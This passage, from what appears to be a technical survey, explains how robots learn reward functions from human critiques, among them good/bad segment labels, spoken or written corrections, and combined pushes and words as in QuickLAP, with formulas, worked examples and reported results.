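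Here b is the current belief. Without the weights, the robot would favour actions for which one label would be very surprising but will almost certainly never be given. In the laptop example, crossing is the most informative action to show because the two rewards differ most on it.

Finding the most informative whole trajectory is harder, because four possible moves give 65,536 sequences of eight steps. Picking the most informative move at each step would be faster, but the resulting path could wander back and forth and be hard to judge. ARC instead takes reward functions from its samples, plans the best trajectory for each, and shows the trajectory with the highest total expected information. When evaluating each step, it assumes that the earlier steps received their expected labels. These assumptions accumulate, so each step counts for 10% less than the one before.

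In an illustration on a 5×5 grid, Cui and Niekum gave the robot two demonstrations and then let it request a label for one action at a time. It tended to choose actions in parts of the grid whose features it had not yet seen. Its policy's loss fell from 60% to 32% after one label and to zero after four.

### Results with a simulated critic

The main tests used 8×8 grids with random true weights and 8, 16, 32 or 48 features, and there were 100 runs for each number of features. ARC showed one eight-step trajectory per query. Cui and Niekum compared ARC with randomly chosen trajectories and with active sampling, an older method that collects demonstrations of the best action in the states where the robot is least sure what to do. Active sampling received eight of these demonstrations per query.

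Active sampling had an advantage per query because knowing the best action is usually more informative than knowing that one action is bad. After four queries, ARC's loss was about midway between the losses of active sampling and random trajectories. After twelve queries, ARC's loss was very close to active sampling's, and it was lower than active sampling's on the grids with fewer features.

ARC did best when Cui and Niekum compared the three methods by labelling effort. They counted each cut, label or demonstrated action as one unit, and an eight-step trajectory needed only about two cuts on average. This count favours ARC because it leaves out the time a person spends watching the trajectory and deciding where to cut. But choosing the best action for a robot in an unfamiliar position may be much harder than making a cut.

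In the object-placement task, also simulated, the robot learned where to put an object relative to two others on a table, using 32 features for positions and distances. Cui and Niekum tested four true reward functions, with 100 runs for each. After five queries, ARC had lower loss and less uncertainty than both other methods. One of the four rewards made several actions equally good. Active sampling did worse with this reward because its simulated expert did not demonstrate all of those actions. ARC still did well, despite its biased treatment of ties, because it could collect "good" labels for several actions in the same state.

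A program that knew the true reward and the best policy generated all the labels, so the experiments measure how much information perfect critiques contain and don't test how well people can give them. Cui and Niekum did test noisy labels, at noise levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, on grids with 16 features. Noise affected ARC's performance, and at 40% noise ARC did better with β below 100. With β at 100, one wrong label can nearly rule out the true reward.

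People may also make systematic errors. Suppose the owner labels the whole stretch above the laptop bad, including the last step, when the cup moves clear of it. That step was the robot's best available action, but ARC would treat the label as evidence that moving away from the laptop was a mistake. The simulated critic judged each action separately and would have ended the segment one step earlier.

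Computing time was another obstacle. ARC runs MCMC twice for every action in every candidate trajectory, and each MCMC step requires solving a planning problem. Brown and colleagues measured 865.7 seconds (more than 14 minutes) per query on grids with 48 features. Their own risk-aware method can also collect critiques, by showing what the robot's current policy would do from the riskiest state. This took 0.01 seconds and worked better than random queries, although ARC still learned more per query.

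Brown and colleagues also object that ARC selects for information about the reward regardless of whether it would improve the robot's behaviour. Later work on requesting demonstrations treats learning the reward and improving behaviour as separate goals. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expected information gain to request whole trajectories, and notes that an earlier rule for choosing them can prevent learning completely. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims mainly for a policy that performs well, but recommends information gain about the reward when the goal is to learn the reward.

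### A label compared with a push

Suppose the cup passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and the owner wants at least 25. A push that moves it to 30 centimetres shows the robot which way to move the cup and roughly how far. A "bad" label shows only that something about the segment was wrong. It could be the distance, the height, the tilt or the speed. To find the owner's minimum distance from labels, the robot has to try different distances. If it keeps everything else the same, a "good" label at 30 centimetres places the minimum between 10 and 30, and a "bad" label at 20 narrows the range to between 20 and 30.

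Labels avoid two problems with pushes. The owner can't accidentally twist the robot's wrist while labelling a segment, and the robot doesn't have to infer the rest of an intended trajectory, because the owner has judged a complete one. A "good" label is also clearer evidence of approval than a lack of pushes.

However, people may call a motion good because it is acceptable rather than the best. An owner who wants the robot to stay at least 25 centimetres away would approve of a path at 25 centimetres or one at 40. ARC would treat either approval as evidence that the robot had chosen one of the best possible actions, and could learn to prefer whichever distance the robot happened to show.

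### Segment labels on robot video

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly used segment labels to train neural networks that score video of a robot at work, rather than to update a belief over a few reward weights. In *Beyond Success* (2025), which stays closest to good/bad labels, annotators mark short segments where quality matters, such as pushing a plate past other objects, and give a reward of 1 if the robot meets the requirement and 0 if not. *ARM* (2026) uses three labels (progressing, stagnant and regressing) because people find scoring every frame with a number tiring and do it inconsistently. In *HELP* (2026), annotators mark the moments when the robot starts to make progress, stall, lose ground or recover.

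Such labels do not show how much progress a mistake undoes. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot assembling a model aeroplane in nine subtasks. If the robot drops a screw halfway through the seventh, it loses its progress on that screw but not the six finished subtasks. Annotators therefore mark the end of each subtask and any interval where the robot works poorly or loses progress. A fixed rule turns these marks into a progress curve, which in this example falls from 6.5/9 to 6/9. A network learns to predict the curve, and increases in predicted progress become rewards.

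Twelve annotators labelled 100 recorded motions in four ways, and two reviewers checked each annotation:

| What annotators marked | Accepted without revision | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Quality of execution only | 90% | 1.4 |
| Ends of subtasks only | 96% | 1.1 |
| Ends of subtasks and quality | 90% | 1.5 |

Acceptance shows only that the annotators followed the instructions, and the curve may not match anyone's own view of progress. The rule gives every subtask equal credit and resets credit for the current subtask to zero after a failure, so the designer still decides how much each label is worth.

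Cao and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards improve robot policies. On two tasks for which the reward model was given no labels, the policies succeeded in 13 of 20 and 8 of 12 trials, compared with 10 and 5 for the best competing rewards. On two assembly tasks lasting several minutes, giving more weight to actions that increased predicted progress led to 7 successes in 12 trials on each task, compared with 5 when all actions were weighted equally. Each comparison used only a few trials, but the learned rewards did better in all of them.

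In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show more directly how labels can convey a preference. They cut about 100 robot attempts at each task into segments and labelled each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, which took two to three hours. While cleaning a whiteboard, the robot sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand. The board still got cleaner, but it wobbled and could have tipped over, so the researchers labelled these segments as adjustment, with zero reward. After further training, the robot stopped using this grip. It cleaned the board in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 when it learned only from whether each attempt had succeeded.

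Chen and colleagues contrast this work with live corrections, which a skilled operator has to make at exactly the right moment. The labels were less useful for flattening crumpled shorts, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an attempt had made the cloth flatter. The robot succeeded in only 8 of 12 trials.

#### How finely to cut

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyses how the number of segments affects learning. It models the probability of a thumbs up with a sigmoid function of the segment's total reward r:

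$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

Unlike ARC's formula, this one allows two equally good segments to both have a high probability of approval. But the curve flattens as r grows, so labels on long segments can reveal little about individual steps. Suppose a motion has eight steps, each worth 1. Lowering one step's reward to 0 reduces the probability of a thumbs up from 73% to 50% for that step alone, but only from 99.97% to 99.91% for the whole motion. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to algorithms that choose both the number of segments and where to cut.

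Shorter segments do not always help. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) trained policies to produce motions of a requested quality. On the Square task, the policy succeeded 84.3% of the time with one quality label per trajectory, 48.0% with labels for short segments and 71.0% with both. The labels came from measured scores instead of human judgement, and the method trained a policy directly instead of learning a reward. The result still suggests a risk in making segments too short. A segment's score depended strongly on the stage of the task, so scores for approaching an object and inserting it are not directly comparable.

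## Turning spoken or written critiques into reward updates

Someone who criticises the robot in words can name the fault, whereas a "bad" label leaves the robot to infer it. They can also mention routes the arm never took and objects it has not yet encountered. But everyday remarks seldom include distances, so the robot has to estimate them, whereas a physical push would have shown them directly.

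| What the owner says | What the robot can take from it | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Not like that" | The motion as a whole was poor | Which feature was at fault, and what to do instead |
| "Farther from the laptop" | One feature, and the direction to change it | How much farther, and how long a detour that is worth |
| "Never carry coffee over the laptop" | A condition that holds from now on | How wide a margin to keep |
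| "You'll ruin my electronics" | A consideration that may not be among its features | Which objects count, and how much they matter |

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes language as rich but often too vague to use alone, so it pairs stated reasons with comparisons between motions. Methods that use only language have to resolve this vagueness another way, usually with training data or a rule the designer chose.

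### Praise and blame as measurements

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat each remark as a noisy measurement of the reward weights. Off-the-shelf software scores how positive or negative the words are, which gives a number ζ. The robot then works out which features the remark is about and lists them in a vector f. The model is a linear regression:

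$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f \cdot \theta,\ \sigma^2)$$

The contents of f depend on the form of the remark:

- **Evaluative**, such as "Good job". The remark is about what the robot just did, so f holds the feature counts of that motion.
- **Imperative**, such as "Top left would have been better". Here f holds the feature counts of the actions the speaker recommends.
- **Descriptive**, such as "I think Yellow is bad". Only the features the speaker names get a non-zero entry.

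The robot scales f so that its entries add up to one, then updates a Gaussian belief over the weights. The arithmetic is that of the Kalman filter for physical corrections, without drift. Suppose the coffee robot has just carried the cup over the laptop and the table for equally long. With the prior variance of 25 and noise variance of ½ that Sumers and colleagues use, and a sentiment of −10, two possible remarks have these effects:

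| | Laptop weight | Table weight | Laptop variance | Table variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remark | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| "Not a good move" | −9.6 | −9.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 | −12.0 |
| "The laptop is bad" | −9.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 0 |

A general complaint is as ambiguous as a push that moves the robot away from both the laptop and the table, because neither shows which object the person cares about. A specific complaint about the laptop settles the reward weight for the laptop but leaves the weight for the table as uncertain as before.

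The size of the change is less trustworthy, because the software measures how strongly someone words a remark, not how much they care. In the game Sumers and colleagues used for their tests, the remark "The light-blue squares are high valued" received a sentiment score of +13. That remark alone would put the value of blue squares at about 12.7 ± 0.7, although no object in the game was worth more than 10.

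In that game, a learner had eight seconds to steer an on-screen robot and collect coloured shapes, while a teacher who could see the shapes' values sent chat messages between rounds. Across 104 pairs of people, 63% of rounds contained evaluative remarks, 34% descriptive ones and 6% imperative ones. Teachers tended to describe the valuable shapes at first, then switch to praise as the learner improved.

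Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The score is the percentage of the best possible result, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Score with live teachers |
|---|---|
| Regression as described | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the human conversations | 35.0 |
| Regression with two assumptions about what speakers imply | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners had a small advantage because they also saw their scores. The first added assumption is that a remark with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", is a recommendation. The second is that features the teacher leaves out are not worth pursuing, so the program lowers their weights. Both suit a game in which people mostly point out what to collect and ignoring a shape carries no penalty. They could backfire on a robot arm. If an owner called out "The laptop!" in alarm, the program would raise the laptop's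 weight. It would also lower the table's weight each time a remark mentioned only the laptop, which would make the robot keep off the table.

The neural network had trouble with negative remarks about features because teachers seldom made them, but complaints about a robot arm would often take that form.

The Gaussian represents uncertainty about the weights, and σ² allows for imprecise wording. However, a classifier first decides which of the three forms a remark takes, and the program keeps only the classifier's top choice. If the classifier mistakes a recommendation for praise, the update reduces uncertainty about the weights of the wrong features.

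### The motion that "farther" implies

A critique such as "Farther from the laptop" compares the motion the robot has shown with one that nobody has seen. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) has the robot construct a stand-in for the unseen motion. The method first trains two encoders on pairs of trajectories, where each pair comes with a sentence describing how the second trajectory differs from the first. One encoder turns a trajectory into a vector z, and the other turns a sentence into a vector v. Training aligns v with the difference between the two trajectories' vectors and does not consider whether anyone would like the change.

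When the owner later watches a trajectory and comments on it, the robot takes z + v as the vector of the trajectory the owner would prefer. It trains a reward network to score this implied trajectory above the one it showed:

$$P(\text{implied} \succ \text{shown}) = \frac{e^{R(z+v)}}{e^{R(z+v)} + e^{R(z)}}$$

The owner could have complained about the speed or the height. Since they mentioned the laptop instead, that change would probably help most, so the network also learns to score z + v above z + v′ for other sentences v′ that the owner could have said. This is reward-rational choice with a collection of sentences as the choice set. In simulation, the two parts together worked better than either alone.

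The words still don't determine how much farther the cup should go. Training keeps the length of every sentence's vector close to 1, so "slightly farther" and "much farther" imply steps of about the same size. If R were a weighted sum of the entries of z, z would cancel out of the formula and only θ · v would remain. An owner who wanted 25 centimetres might say "farther" at 10 and "closer" at 40, and under such a reward these remarks would look contradictory. A neural network can learn a reward that peaks in between, but only if the owner comments on motions from both sides of the peak.

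Yang and colleagues also tried using each sentence only to pick a better trajectory, without learning a reward. The trajectories improved, but the robot could get stuck in a loop between good ones because it kept no record of each sentence after acting on it.

Ten people then taught a real arm to take a spoon from a wall while keeping clear of a pan, using 20 rounds of typed remarks and 20 rounds of pairwise comparisons. Their survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for language, and each language round took 11.3% less time, including typing, because they had to watch only one motion. They also rated the learned behaviour over the whole session significantly better with language (p < 0.05), but eight participants found comparisons convenient, while six said the same of language. The robot had learned from examples about speed, the pan and grasping the spoon, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge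 that it can't interpret remarks about objects missing from its training data.

#### Choosing a motion worth commenting on

Yang and colleagues showed people random trajectories. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, add a belief over the weights of a linear reward and use it to choose what to show. Their model of the speaker makes a sentence more likely the better it matches the difference between the person's best trajectory and the one on show. If all the vectors have length 1, the best trajectory's vector equals θ, so the match is

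$$v \cdot (\theta - z)$$

This version depends on z, unlike the linear version of the training formula, so "farther" at 10 centimetres and "closer" at 40 centimetres now support the same preference.

The robot shows the trajectory with the largest value of

$$H(\ell \mid \xi) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\ell \mid \xi, \theta)\big]$$

where ℓ is the person's remark and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the remark. The second is small when a person with any given preferences would know what to say. A motion with six small faults does badly on the second count, because the owner could mention any of them.

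In a study with ten people, this raised survey scores by an average of 8.31% over random choice. Hirota and colleagues use the belief only to select the trajectories. They train a separate neural network on the answers, because using the average of the belief as the reward gave jumpier and less accurate results in simulation. The encoder also gives each sentence a single vector, so the robot cannot record uncertainty about whether "back off" refers to distance or speed.

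### Writing a sentence into the planner's reward

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, have a network translate a sentence directly into a new term in the reward the planner uses. The network also receives an overhead image of the scene and the arm's position. It produces a map with a value for every position in the image, a similar map for speed, and a mask M that marks where the map applies. The planner then maximises

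$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{limits}} + M \cdot R_{\text{words}}$$

where R_limits covers collisions and the arm's joint limits.

The mask also determines how long a correction affects the reward. If the mask covers the whole map, as it should for "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle", the robot adds the new term permanently. If it covers only a path, as for "go to the left of the bottle", the robot treats the sentence as an intermediate goal. It suspends the task reward until it reaches that goal, then drops the new term. A person could use the same words to express a lasting preference for the left side, but the robot would still drop the term after reaching the goal.

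For "stay away", the training maps increase the reward with distance from the object's centre. Suppose the cup moves along a line, the task reward falls by 1 for every centimetre between the cup and its goal, and the new term rises by w for every centimetre between the cup and the laptop. Moving the cup a centimetre past the goal, away from the laptop, changes the total reward by w − 1. If w is below 1, the cup stops at its goal, and if w is above 1, it keeps going until something else stops it. The value of w comes from the scale of the maps the designers trained the network on, not from the owner's words.

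Sharma and colleagues trained the network on 100 simulated scenes, each with two of four household objects. On tasks where the planner got stuck before reaching its goal, one typed correction led to success 81% of the time and two led to success 93% of the time. Most of this is help with planning, since a hint to go round the other side of a box does not reveal what anyone prefers. A separate test with no goal except the one in the sentence shows how well the network understood different instructions:

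| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Faster or slower | 100% |
| Stay away from an object | 95% |
| In front of an object | 76% |
| Left of an object | 45% |
| Behind an object | 20% |

On a real Franka arm, the method handled new wording in 17 of 20 cases but new objects in only 4 of 10. The survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) points out that flat maps of this kind work poorly in three-dimensional scenes. An overhead map can keep the coffee from passing over the laptop, but it can't represent an owner's willingness to let the cup pass half a metre above it.

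The method does not represent uncertainty about what the speaker meant, because the network outputs only its most probable map. When the scene contained two objects of the same type, the network drew a path to each, so the planner received two goals with no sign that the speaker had meant only one.

### Editing the list of features

A remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" may mean that the robot's list of features is wrong. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, called FLEX, uses a language model to repair the list before the robot learns any weights. It makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

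1. **Add.** If no existing feature covers the remark, the model writes a new one, here distance from the laptop.
2. **Generalise.** The model infers a broader intention behind the remark, such as protecting electronics, and widens features to match. The laptop feature now covers phones too.
3. **Mask.** The model judges whether each feature is still relevant and removes those that are not, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

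Masking comes last so that the model evaluates the features in their final form. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations with the usual Boltzmann model. The method uses both language and demonstrations because words are good for identifying what matters, while demonstrations show how much of one thing a person will trade for another.

The researchers compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that starts with a long list and only removes them, and a language model that rewrites the whole list in one go. In small navigation worlds with hot kitchen appliances or dangerous terrain to avoid, the learned rewards led to these scores, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst:

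| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds | Only removes | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The comparison with the single rewrite is the most informative, because that method could make any edit and still did worse. Breaking the job into steps evidently helps the language model.

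A simulated seven-joint Franka arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past paper goods, or a bowling ball past fragile objects. Each task had five rounds of correction, and the objects changed between rounds. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features. The researchers designed the rounds so that every type of edit would be needed at some point, which puts methods with fewer edit types at a disadvantage.

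Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly better than the adding method at the task, at understanding them and at avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.035, 0.006 and 0.047). Only the difference in understanding was significant between FLEX and the removing method (p = 0.031). The researchers later combined these corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a real Franka arm, which nobody corrected while it was learning. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

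All these tasks involved preferences that most people share, which a language model can guess. The researchers say that such guesses fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, an owner might want the robot to keep the cup away from only the laptop, because it is borrowed, and to carry the cup near their old phone. FLEX could still extend the laptop feature to the phone, and then no weight on that shared feature could make the robot treat the two differently.

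FLEX also does not use remarks to estimate feature weights, only to choose features. "Stay even further away from the laptop" is evidence about the laptop's weight, but the robot would have to learn that weight from another demonstration. The derivation starts from a probability distribution over feature sets, but the robot keeps only the set the language model proposes. Its belief over weights is then conditional on that set, so it contains no information about a feature the model masked by mistake.

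MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) keeps several interpretations of the feedback by using a language model to represent a distribution over preference functions. It conditions this distribution on both remarks and rankings of trajectories, and chooses further questions to reduce the uncertainty.

### What "no, gently" leaves unsaid

People often leave out the reason for a correction because they think it is obvious. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, give the example of wiping a table, where marker pen needs firm, quick strokes and spilled almonds need gentle, slow ones. A robot told "no, wipe almonds gently" learns the whole rule, but one told only "no, gently" isn't told which feature of the situation called for gentleness.

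If the teacher's remarks are true and relevant, the robot can learn more than one thing from even the short version. "No" can only refer to what the robot just did, so its last movement was not gentle. Even if the robot has never heard "gently" before, it now has an example of what the word does not mean. The correction also implies that some rule requires gentleness in this situation.

The program keeps every candidate rule and scores each one with a Beta distribution, which amounts to a running count of evidence for the rule, a, and against it, b. Its belief in the rule is a/(a + b). Suppose the coffee robot hurries past the laptop with an open cup and its owner says "no, slowly". Each count starts at 1. Later the robot hurries across an empty table with an open cup, and the owner says "yes":

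| Candidate rule | At the start | After "no, slowly" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly with an open cup | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Go slowly near the laptop | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Go slowly with an open cup near the laptop | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the program is uncertain whether a description fits, for instance because it is still learning which colours count as red, it adds the probability of a fit instead of a whole count. So this method represents uncertainty about both the rule the speaker had in mind and the meaning of the words. It learns rules instead of reward weights, but a designer could use each rule as a feature.

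The program also learns what words mean when the teacher says "yes". If it is confident that a situation calls for gentleness and the teacher approves, it counts the movement as an example of "gently". In these experiments the teacher always said "yes" when nothing was wrong. Silence would be weaker evidence of approval, just as not pushing the robot's arm is.

Appelgren and Lascarides tested the idea with a simulated teacher. Coloured shapes stood in for the substances, and curves stood in for the wiping movements. Each trial had 100 situations, and the average number of mistakes over five trials was:

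| What the program learned from | Teacher always states the whole rule | Teacher leaves out half the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random movements) | 16 | 31 |
| Only "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Everything except "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Everything except examples of what words don't mean | 10 | 22 |
| Everything | 5 | 11 |

Learning from everything was significantly better than each alternative. But the program's model of dialogue was hand-coded and covers only three types of remark. A teacher who said "no" because they had changed their mind or were talking to somebody else would violate its assumptions.

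### Corrections that bypass the reward

A sentence can also change what a robot does without changing any estimate of what the person wants. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, study vision-language-action policies, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. They leave the network as it is. After a failed attempt, a person writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", and a language model extracts the direction, the size and the time window. The robot then adds a small push of its own in that window:

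$$a_t^{\text{corrected}} = a_t + \delta_t$$

Kwon and colleagues use a fixed table to convert words of degree into step sizes. "Slightly" means 30–50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 50–80%, and "much" means 80–100%. The language model picks a value within the range. They set these ranges from a few trials, and the method does not represent uncertainty about them. If the robot fails again, the person revises the sentence.

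To see which failures this could fix, they sorted the failures of two such policies on 90 unfamiliar simulated tasks:

| Type of failure | Share of failing instructions, by policy |
|---|---|
| Misunderstands the task, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl" | 47% and 50% |
| Picks the wrong object | 25% and 22% |
| Reaches the right target but moves too far, too little or too weakly | 23% and 22% |
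| Abandons a later step | 5% and 7% |

An added push can fix only the third type. On a real xArm7 whose base the researchers had moved, corrections raised success at picking and placing familiar objects from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions, and with a new object from 2 to 24. Success at folding a shirt and at stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30. In simulation, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves and did not check how many failures a second attempt without corrections would have fixed. Corrections generated by a vision-language model from the same videos recovered none, apparently because the model got the size and timing of the errors wrong.

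These are mostly errors of skill. If a gripper closes two centimetres too high, the robot's reward may already be right, in which case changing it would be a mistake. The opposite mistake is to treat a preference as an error of skill. If an owner said "left, more" as the cup approached the laptop, the robot would move the cup left at the same moment in every later run, even after the owner had moved the laptop to the other side.

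The push can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. When Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued five of the nine failures but ruined eight of the 41 successes. They note that the robot learns nothing from the correction. They contrast this with QuickLAP, which turns a similar analysis of a remark into reward weights, and with newer systems that store corrections for reuse.

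### When the speaker is mistaken

Speakers can be wrong as well as vague. They may misremember where they put something or misjudge from across the room what the cup is about to pass over. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) treat a factual correction as a claim that may be false. The robot can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker.

If the claim is true with probability q, and wrongly accepting or rejecting it has loss L, then accepting has an expected loss of (1 − q)L and rejecting has an expected loss of qL. Looking takes some effort but settles the question if the robot can see everything relevant. Asking also takes effort, and the reply may be unhelpful or wrong. The robot picks the response with the lowest expected loss.

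In one of their examples, a simulated user says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. With q = 0.5 and L = 1, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected loss of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, so it rejects the claim.

Background knowledge can make the trip unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues estimate q from how often each kind of object appeared in each kind of place in training games. In their main experiments, L was 6 and each action carried a penalty of 1. A check that takes one action is then worthwhile only when 6 × min(q, 1 − q) is more than 1, which means q is between about 17% and 83%. Outside that range, the robot should act on what it already believes.

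They tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, using matched pairs of true and false claims, so accepting every correction was right exactly half the time. With background knowledge, the method made four errors in 340 scenarios and four in a further 308. Its combined cost of effort and errors was lower than always checking by 0.493 and 0.577 per scenario, respectively. It also did better than deciding from background knowledge alone, which led to 32 errors in the second set. But it was not clearly better than a version that could ask the speaker but never look (difference −0.208, confidence interval −0.630 to 0.224).

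This method models uncertainty about whether the speaker is right, but not about what they mean, because it receives each claim in a standard form. The experiments used no human speakers or cameras, and looking always gave a complete list of what was there. Every method eventually finished every task, so the errors caused delays but no lasting harm.

The robot cannot check a preference in the same way. It can open a cabinet to see whether it contains a saltshaker, but it cannot find out by looking whether its owner wants more space around the laptop, and the owner is usually the best authority on that. Many complaints combine a preference with a factual claim. "Don't take it over my laptop" expresses a preference about laptops and implies that a laptop is on the planned route. If the object is really a black tray, the robot should keep the preference and reject the claim about the route.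 A method that treated the remark as a whole and linked the owner's disapproval to the features of the motion they had just watched would lower the weight on passing over trays.

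## Combining a push with words

Suppose a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone, and the new path also passes further from a puddle. The steering shows roughly how far the car should move, but not whether the driver was avoiding the cone or the puddle. Saying "Stay away from the cones" gives the reason but no distance, so a driver who steers and speaks at the same time gives the car both.

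In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) combine the push and the words into a single update of the reward weights. QuickLAP uses the words to identify the reason for the push, whereas the one-feature rule would attribute the push to the puddle if the car happened to gain more distance from the puddle than from the cone. Abi Nader and colleagues first posted the method in November 2025, and the version they presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026 covers a robot arm as well as a simulated car.

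### Two language-model calls and one formula

The robot computes the change in feature counts, ΔΦ, from the push as before. It then sends ΔΦ and the person's sentence to a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments), which it calls twice.

The first call marks the features that the sentence concerns, with r_i = 1 for relevant features and 0 for the rest. The second call proposes a shift μ_i in each reward weight and a confidence m_i between 0 and 1. If someone shouts "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, the model should mark both features and propose small shifts with moderate confidence. If they shout "Stay away from cones", it should mark only the cone feature and propose a large shift with high confidence.

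The marks set the prior. Each weight gets a bell curve around its current value with variance α(r_i + ε), where ε is one millionth, so the weight of an unmarked feature can hardly move. The confidence sets the variance of the language observation:

$$\sigma_i^2 = k^2\,\frac{(1-m_i)^2}{(0.001+m_i)^2}$$

The driving experiments used k = 1.2. The variance is zero at full confidence and very large when confidence is close to zero. Abi Nader and colleagues consider it infeasible to model how a person picks one sentence out of all possible sentences, so they treat μ_i as a noisy measurement of the gap between the person's weight and the robot's. Sumers and colleagues' regression was similar but used a fixed amount of noise.

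With the usual approximation for the push, the log-probability of a weight θ_i is, up to a constant,

$$\theta_i\,\Delta\Phi_i \;-\; \frac{(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2}{2\alpha(r_i+\varepsilon)} \;-\; \frac{\big(\mu_i-(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})\big)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i^{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}, \qquad \Lambda_i = \frac{1}{\alpha(r_i+\varepsilon)}$$

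For a marked feature, this is a weighted average of the step αΔΦ_i that the push alone would cause and the step μ_i that the language model proposes. The push's weight is σ_i²/(σ_i² + α), so it shrinks as the language model's confidence grows.

The same calculation gives a new variance for each weight, but the robot keeps only the weights. The next correction starts again from a variance set by the marks, so, as with the basic update, the robot never becomes more certain, even when many pushes and remarks agree.

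### The cone and the puddle

Suppose the driver's push changes the distance features for the cone and the puddle by (0.6, 0.5), and the driver says "Steer clear of the cone." The language model marks only the cone and proposes raising its weight by 2 with a confidence of 0.8. With α at 1, σ² for the cone is 0.09, and the cone's weight rises by (0.09 × 0.6 + 2)/(0.09 + 1), or 1.88. If both weights start at 1, the three versions of the update compare as follows:

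| What the robot uses | Change in cone weight | Change in puddle weight | Cone weight relative to puddle weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push alone | +0.60 | +0.50 | 1.1 times |
| Push and marks | +0.60 | 0.00 | 1.6 times |
| Push, marks and proposed shift | +1.88 | 0.00 | 2.9 times |

The marks remove the false lesson about the puddle, but they leave the step for the cone as small as before. The larger step comes from the proposed shift, and its size depends heavily on the confidence:

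| Stated confidence | Push's share of the step | Change in cone weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +0.60 |
| 0.2 | 96% | +0.66 |
| 0.5 | 59% | +1.18 |
| 0.8 | 8% | +1.88 |
| 1 | 0% | +2.00 |

To keep the weights stable, Abi Nader and colleagues cap each proposed shift at five times the size of the feature change, which is 3 for the cone here. If the push leaves a feature unchanged, that feature's cap is zero, so a driver who steers round the cone and adds "and slow down" teaches the car nothing about speed unless the steering also changed the speed.

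### Where the 70% comes from

The simulated drivers had fixed true weights. When the car came too close to a cone, the driver corrected it with the path the planner would have chosen under those weights and one of six sentences, ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone." Each run included four corrections. The error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights after scaling each set to length 1, so it compares only the features' relative importance.

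In a second simulation, a robot arm had to carry a block to a goal without coming near another block. Avoiding the other block took the arm further from the goal, so a push away from it looked like evidence that the goal mattered less.

| Scene | Push alone | Push and marks | QuickLAP | Reduction from push alone | Reduction from push and marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% | 57% |
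| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% | 75% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% | 17% |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% | 28% |
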